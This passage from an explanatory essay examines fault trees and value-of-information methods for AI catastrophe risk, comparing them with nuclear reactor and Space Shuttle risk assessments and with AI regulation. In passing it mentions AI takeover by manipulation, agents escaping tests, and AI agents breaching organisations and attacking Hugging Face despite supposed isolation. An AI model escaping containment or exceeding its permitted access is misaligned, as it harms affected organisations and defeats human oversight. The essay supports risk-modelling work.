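Another objection is that an EVPI leaves out the value of creating new options, which is the purpose of much research. The analyst can add a placeholder for a new programme. If exploratory research has a 10% chance of producing a programme that cuts the risk by 4 points, and the best existing programme cuts it by 1.2, the research is worth 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 points. Both the 10% and the 4 are guesses about a programme nobody has described, much like the probability of an "other" node in a fault tree. Still, leaving the placeholder out would bias the analysis towards research that compares known programmes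 and away from research that might produce better ones.

### Errors in the model

A value of information estimate is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) promotes additional tools for handling uncertainty without probabilities. The structure of a model can also be in doubt. Researchers discussing the Analytica model at a workshop found that Carlsmith's step of $1 trillion in damage fitted badly with some takeover scenarios, such as a quiet coup by manipulation and economic pressure. They recommended giving broader considerations as much weight as the detailed model.

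An alternative is to ask experts directly for the overall risk, which one critic of detailed cyber-risk models expects to give better estimates. Krys, a risk modeller, replies that a detailed model has worked better for obtaining estimates in his team's workshops. He treats whether those estimates can be combined reliably into a total as a separate question. The detailed model has another advantage for choosing research, because a single figure for the total risk doesn't show which uncertainty a study could reduce.

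The method's rankings can be right even when its absolute figures are wrong, provided the error affects every option in the same proportion. Suppose three studies appear to be worth 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 points, but every programme's benefit is really a tenth of the model's estimate. The studies are then worth 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 points, and their order is unchanged. A foundation that has already decided to fund one of them can still choose the first.

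The defence fails if the error affects one option more than another. Leaving nuclear war out of Barrett's example reversed the ranking, even though the other estimates stayed the same. A ranking also cannot show whether the top-ranked study is worth its cost, or whether AI research should get money that could go to pandemics.

Some options are less sensitive to such errors. Baum and Barrett point out that the relative sizes of risks matter less when one action reduces several of them. Food stockpiles, for instance, would help whether a war or a volcano had ruined the harvest. An action that lowers one risk but raises another requires more accurate estimates, because an error could turn a net benefit into a net harm. Baum and Barrett also expect the ambiguity of superintelligence risk to make it hard to calculate an optimal set of actions.

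A foundation can test its ranking of studies by repeating the calculation with different trees. If the same study comes first when the gates change, when Carlsmith's chain has three premises instead of six, and when the probabilities come from the more sceptical experts, the foundation has a better reason to fund it than a single calculation could give. This test can't reveal a mistake that all the trees share.

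### When any study looks worthwhile

When the stakes are very high, almost any research can appear worth its cost. If preventing a catastrophe is worth $1,000 trillion, a study that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth $1 billion. Few studies cost that much, so nearly all of them would pass a simple cost-benefit test, including many that would achieve almost nothing.

The remedy is to compare the study with other uses of the same money. Suppose spending $5 million on a study would lower the risk by 0.001 points through better decisions, while adding $5 million to an existing programme would lower it by 0.01 points. The programme is then ten times as cost-effective, whatever price the funder puts on a catastrophe. Barrett's cost-effectiveness approach uses the same kind of comparison.

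Using value of information to choose research doesn't remove the problem of tiny probabilities. A study given a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe can still rank above one that reliably achieves a little, just because the analyst has overestimated that chance a thousandfold. Nobody has the data to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. On a related question, Baum and Barrett argue that a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction isn't obviously better than saving one life for certain, because even a single death might have lasting effects.

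The calculation itself also takes time and money. Barrett suggests starting with a shallow model that covers many risks and uses only rough ranges, then using the value of information to decide where to add detail. Baum also advises doing a small analysis before committing to a large one, but warns that calculating the value of information adds complexity. A funder can sometimes skip the calculation. If one programme is better for every combination of the ranges' endpoints, more precise figures within those ranges won't change the choice.

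## The record in nuclear power and spaceflight, and the use in AI regulation

Nobody can yet check a fault tree of an AI catastrophe against actual outcomes. Nuclear engineers have fifty years of reactor operation to check theirs against, and the Space Shuttle's 135 flights were enough to rule out some estimates of its safety.

### A core melt once in 20,000 years

In 1957, before fault trees existed, Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

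The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, replaced the poll with event trees and fault trees. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. His team used event trees to lay out thousands of accident sequences, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on data about pumps, valves and operators' mistakes. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They thought their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

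Operating experience was too short to confirm this estimate. American reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which by the 3/*T* rule shows only that melts are rarer than about one in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower, and only the fault and event trees supported the lower figure.

The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident would kill 1,000 people once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that they couldn't prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk estimate.

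Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and the study a pioneering step. But they were certain that the study understated its error bounds, and believed it did so greatly, though they couldn't say by how much or whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

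A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why it was hard to judge whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. The fire burned through cables and disabled many safety systems at once, a type of common-cause failure that Lewis and colleagues thought the study handled inadequately. They were also unconvinced that fires added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded. Yet the operators improvised a way to cool the reactor, and the study gave no credit for improvisation. Inadequate treatment of common-cause failures makes the estimate too low, while ignoring improvisation makes it too high. If each could change the estimate by a factor of ten, the errors might cancel, or the true figure might be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it.

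Lewis and colleagues also objected that some of the team's statistical methods were wrong and that readers could hardly follow any calculation through the report, which made it difficult for outsiders to find mistakes. The team had received about 90 letters of comment on its draft, but the NRC acknowledged, in summarising the review, that the team had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent criticism. In January 1979 the NRC disowned the report's executive summary.

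### Three Mile Island and after

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this finding.

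The accident renewed interest in the method. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that the official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and research priorities. In Wellock's account, officials had first wanted the trees to prove that reactors were safe, but engineers later used them to make reactors safer.

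Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of accident sequences, but it is much weaker evidence for the estimated core-melt rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. American plants have run for close to 5,000 reactor-years since 1975, with one core melt. The study's estimate implies an average of 0.25 melts over that period and about a 22% chance of at least one, so the accident was not very surprising. But a single melt is compatible with a wide range of rates, and the usual 95% interval runs from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year.

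The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, in which severe accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five cores. If we applied the estimate to all of these reactors, we'd expect one melted core. A single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so the five were not independent. If they had been, the probability of at least five would be about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. If we count accidents instead of cores, the probability of at least three is 8%, which is weaker evidence. Removing Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the study never covered, weakens it further.

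The American power industry's research institute, EPRI, thought Lewis and colleagues had been too critical of the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were probably pessimistic and at most a factor of four too optimistic. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) added operating experience from other countries and from US Navy reactors, and argued that the core-melt figure couldn't be an underestimate. It appeared several years before inspectors discovered how much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted. The American record fits EPRI's limit of a factor of four, which implies one expected melt in 5,000 reactor-years. The record also fits rates well outside that limit, so it can't settle the argument about error bounds.

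The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, examined five plants separately. Their estimated rates of core damage differed by more than a factor of ten, so a single figure for "a reactor" had hidden large differences between plants. The NRC expected to rely on the results in its policy on severe accidents, and this time it arranged an outside review before using them, forming a special committee in June 1989 to review the draft.

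The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the assessments assume plants always comply with safety rules, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. It also objects that they assume reactor vessels can't fail, although a weakened vessel forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. An AI company's analyst could easily make the first assumption by entering safeguards as the documents describe them, which could leave out human error. For example, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

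### One in 100 or one in 100,000

During the Apollo programme, one analysis put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such figures would do lasting damage, and the agency stopped producing them. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, which probably hurt the method's reputation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything," and argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic analysis contributed to the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

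The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

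NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk on each flight had been one in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. Under the managers' estimate, it would have been about one in a million. The record therefore refutes the managers' estimate but is consistent with the engineers'.

Opinions about the main engines alone varied almost as much.

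| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, counting only undiscovered problems | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman's figure is a rare example of using data to estimate an "other" node. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, as engineers found and fixed the faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 engine-missions. Each Shuttle had three engines, which raises the risk, but some failures would do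 no further harm, so he left the figure at one in 500 for the whole mission. A company could do something similar with its AI agents by recording how often they fail in a way that nobody had put on the tree. That rate would be little help in estimating the chance of surprises much worse than any so far, and it would be reassuring only if it fell over time, as it did for the engines.

The engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. We would expect that record if the risk per flight were one in 100,000, but it would also be quite likely (76%) if the risk were one in 500.

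Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber rings that sealed these joints had eroded on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. The officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but the measurements it was based on ranged from half to twice its predictions. NASA treated the safe landings after earlier erosion as evidence of safety, whereas a precursor analysis would have counted each eroded ring as a partly completed accident.

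NASA took up probabilistic assessment after Challenger, but its first results still greatly underestimated the risk. About a dozen years after the first launch, its analysts calculated risks for the early flights that were many times lower than those they later assigned in hindsight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. According to the space history site collectSPACE, the recalculated chance of disaster was one in 9 on each of the first nine flights and one in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger.

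On this analysis, even the worried engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of ten. This can't be confirmed from the flight record, because exactly one loss in the first 25 flights is about equally likely with the hindsight figures (19%) and with a constant risk of one in 100 (20%). The argument for the higher figures is that the later model includes causes of failure that people learned about from the two accidents and from other flights. No one's tree included these causes in 1981, and better data on the existing branches wouldn't have added them.

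NASA nevertheless found uses for the Shuttle assessment. According to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, programme managers first used it to judge upgrades, such as an electric auxiliary power unit, and later to support reviews before launch, decisions during flights and the choice of whether to fly to the Hubble Space Telescope. As with the password in the company's tree, an estimate of how much an upgrade would reduce risk can be roughly right even when the estimate of total risk is badly wrong, provided the routes to failure missing from the assessment don't involve the upgraded part.

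### A tree without an outcome to check

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, uses a fault tree to model how the United States or Russia could mistake a false alarm for an attack by the other and launch its missiles in response. The paper uses public information about warning systems and near misses to estimate how often false alarms occur. The tree also requires the probability that leaders would launch after a false alarm, and the only direct evidence is that they never have.

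That evidence is thin. If leaders had faced four serious false alarms and launched after none of them, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an alarm leads to a launch would still be 53%, because at that rate four alarms would pass without a launch one time in twenty. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 90% interval for the annual probability of war accordingly spans more than a factor of 100.

If the annual risk of war were 0.1%, sixty years would pass without one 94% of the time. At 1%, this would happen 55% of the time, and at 5%, only 5% of the time. The long peace is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it does little to distinguish between the lower ones.

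They also intended the tree to help compare ways to reduce the risk, and the missing probability matters less for this purpose. Halving the number of serious false alarms would halve the risk of a war that starts this way, whether leaders would launch after one alarm in ten or one in a thousand. Comparing that measure with giving leaders more time to decide is harder, because the analyst has to estimate how much the extra time would change the probability of a launch, which nobody has measured.

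A tree for loss of control over AI is more like this one than like a reactor's. Tests and incidents give some information about the early steps, such as how often agents escape from a test, but there is no comparable information about the last steps.

### What reactor analysts had to work with

Lewis and colleagues recommended fault and event trees for cases where there was adequate data or enough expertise to make credible judgements. Where data were lacking, they still wanted analysts to use the trees to map accident sequences, but without pressure to put numbers on what nobody could quantify. They advised against using the method to determine absolute probabilities, even for parts of a reactor, unless the data were adequate and the analyst could quantify the uncertainty.

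Reactors meet the first condition better than AI systems do because many plants use similar pumps and valves, so data on failures accumulate quickly even when accidents are rare. Many companies may also use the same AI model, but developers replace their models within months, and a new model can make the old record out of date. Rasmussen's team recognised the same problem over a longer period. They wouldn't multiply their figure by the 1,000 reactors that might be expected in 2000, because they thought designs could change too much between 1975 and 2000 for the estimate to carry over.

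Independent review also depends on what reviewers can see. Lewis and colleagues had a year, the full study and the cooperation of the NRC's staff, and still struggled to follow the calculations. To review an AI company's tree, an outsider would need the test results and incident records its inputs are based on, and only the company has most of these.

Estimates most need review when the people who produce them benefit from low numbers. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to reassure the public, and Feynman suspected NASA's managers of exaggerating the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Such incentives can distort an estimate even if nobody falsifies anything. If a developer multiplies ten uncertain inputs and lowers each by a fifth, the result falls by a factor of about nine, though each input still looks defensible.

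### What the rules ask of AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice asks signatory companies to model and estimate systemic risks. Its Measure 3.3, on modelling, uses the phrase "state of the art" without defining it. The measure applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which have extra duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Jackson and colleagues find the same gap in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the commitments that 16 AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which also call for risk assessment but largely leave the method open. New York's own law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

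Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't say how probable a material risk must be. Rasmussen's team estimated probabilities for reactor accidents of similar size. They put the chance of $1 billion in damage, in the money of the time, at about one in a million per plant per year, and the chance of an accident that soon killed 50 people at between one in 3 million and one in 10 million. Even if those figures were inaccurate, they were specific enough for others to dispute. Under the bill, two AI developers could describe the same risk as material and mean probabilities a thousand times apart.

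Developers haven't filled the gap with trees of their own. Touzet and colleagues reviewed public work in late 2025, including publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that risk estimates were largely limited to measuring what models can do. The few attempts to quantify risk were seldom based on detailed scenarios and tended to overlook dependence between events. Many developers and researchers have instead worked on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Touzet and colleagues don't accept these as a substitute for risk modelling, because a safety case isn't meant to identify every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They recommend that developers build the risk model first and use it as evidence in the safety case.

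### Whether regulators should set a number

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine *deterministic* and probabilistic requirements. For events that society won't accept, regulators ask for a deterministic guarantee, meaning a demonstration that the system will withstand a specified accident however likely that accident is. For example, a reactor's designers must show that emergency cooling can cope if the largest coolant pipe breaks. Probabilistic requirements cover the wider range of risks. The NRC similarly combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

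For AI, they sketch a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. They leave policymakers to set the limits and to decide questions such as who should do the modelling and how widely to share the results.

Deterministic guarantees are the harder half of the proposal. Engineers can calculate how a pipe will behave from its material and dimensions, but nobody can yet do this for an AI model, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems with provable properties. Some guarantees don't depend on understanding the model. If the company in the earlier examples kept its agent on a machine with no outside connection, the agent couldn't send the database over the network even if it tried. But somebody has to make sure the machine really is isolated,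 since OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated when they attacked Hugging Face.

The objection to numerical limits is that they would demand more precision than the estimates have. Lewis and colleagues found that people had already misused the Reactor Safety Study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, a question Rasmussen's team had deliberately left to the public. For advanced AI, Wisakanto and colleagues want estimates in coarse bands and consider precise probabilities inappropriate where there is little or no history.

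Suppose a regulator allows a system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 per year. A developer's median estimate is one in 20,000 per year, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution.

| 90% interval around the median | Mean estimate | Chance that the true figure is above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 5 either way | 1 in 12,000 | 24% |
| a factor of 50 either way | 1 in 1,200 | 39% |

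If the regulator uses the mean, the system passes in the first row and fails by a wide margin in the second, even though the median is the same in both. The decision then depends on the width of the error bounds, which is the part of the Reactor Safety Study that Lewis and colleagues were most certain was wrong. If the regulator uses the median, the system passes in both rows, and developers neither gain nor lose by admitting more uncertainty. Bands reduce the problem but don't remove it, because an assessor still has to choose a band and the wider interval covers several.

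The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that analysts could use the trees to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. A regulator who sets a very low limit on AI risk would be asking developers for the same kind of proof, with a much shorter history to start from.

The regulator also has to specify whether a limit applies to each system, to all systems together, or to each scenario. If 50 AI systems each just met a limit of one in 10,000 per year, the yearly chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about one in 200, the same as Rasmussen's figure for a melt somewhere among 100 reactors. If the limit applied to each scenario separately, a developer could bring a risky system under the limit by splitting one scenario into ten less likely ones.

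Another approach avoids probabilities by treating some risks as intolerable at any level. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, and to rules on dangerous biological research. Such a rule is simple to state, but it works best for something a person either has or doesn't have, such as a stockpile of nerve gas. A ban on AI systems that "could" help someone make a biological weapon needs a test of how much help counts, and whoever sets that threshold has to consider how likely the help is to lead to an attack.

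Supporters of numerical limits can answer that regulators accept some level of risk whenever they allow a release, and that without a number nobody can tell whether they accepted the same level last time. The objections are weaker against a rule based on how much each safeguard would lower the estimated risk than against a limit on the total. A regulator could require a developer to publish its tree, have outsiders check it, identify the affordable safeguard that would lower the estimate most, and explain why the company hasn't adopted it. This could work even if the total probability were wrong by a large factor, as long as the tree ranked the safeguards correctly. The developer could still leave out a route to catastrophe that would change the ranking, so reviewers would have to look for missing branches as well as check the numbers.
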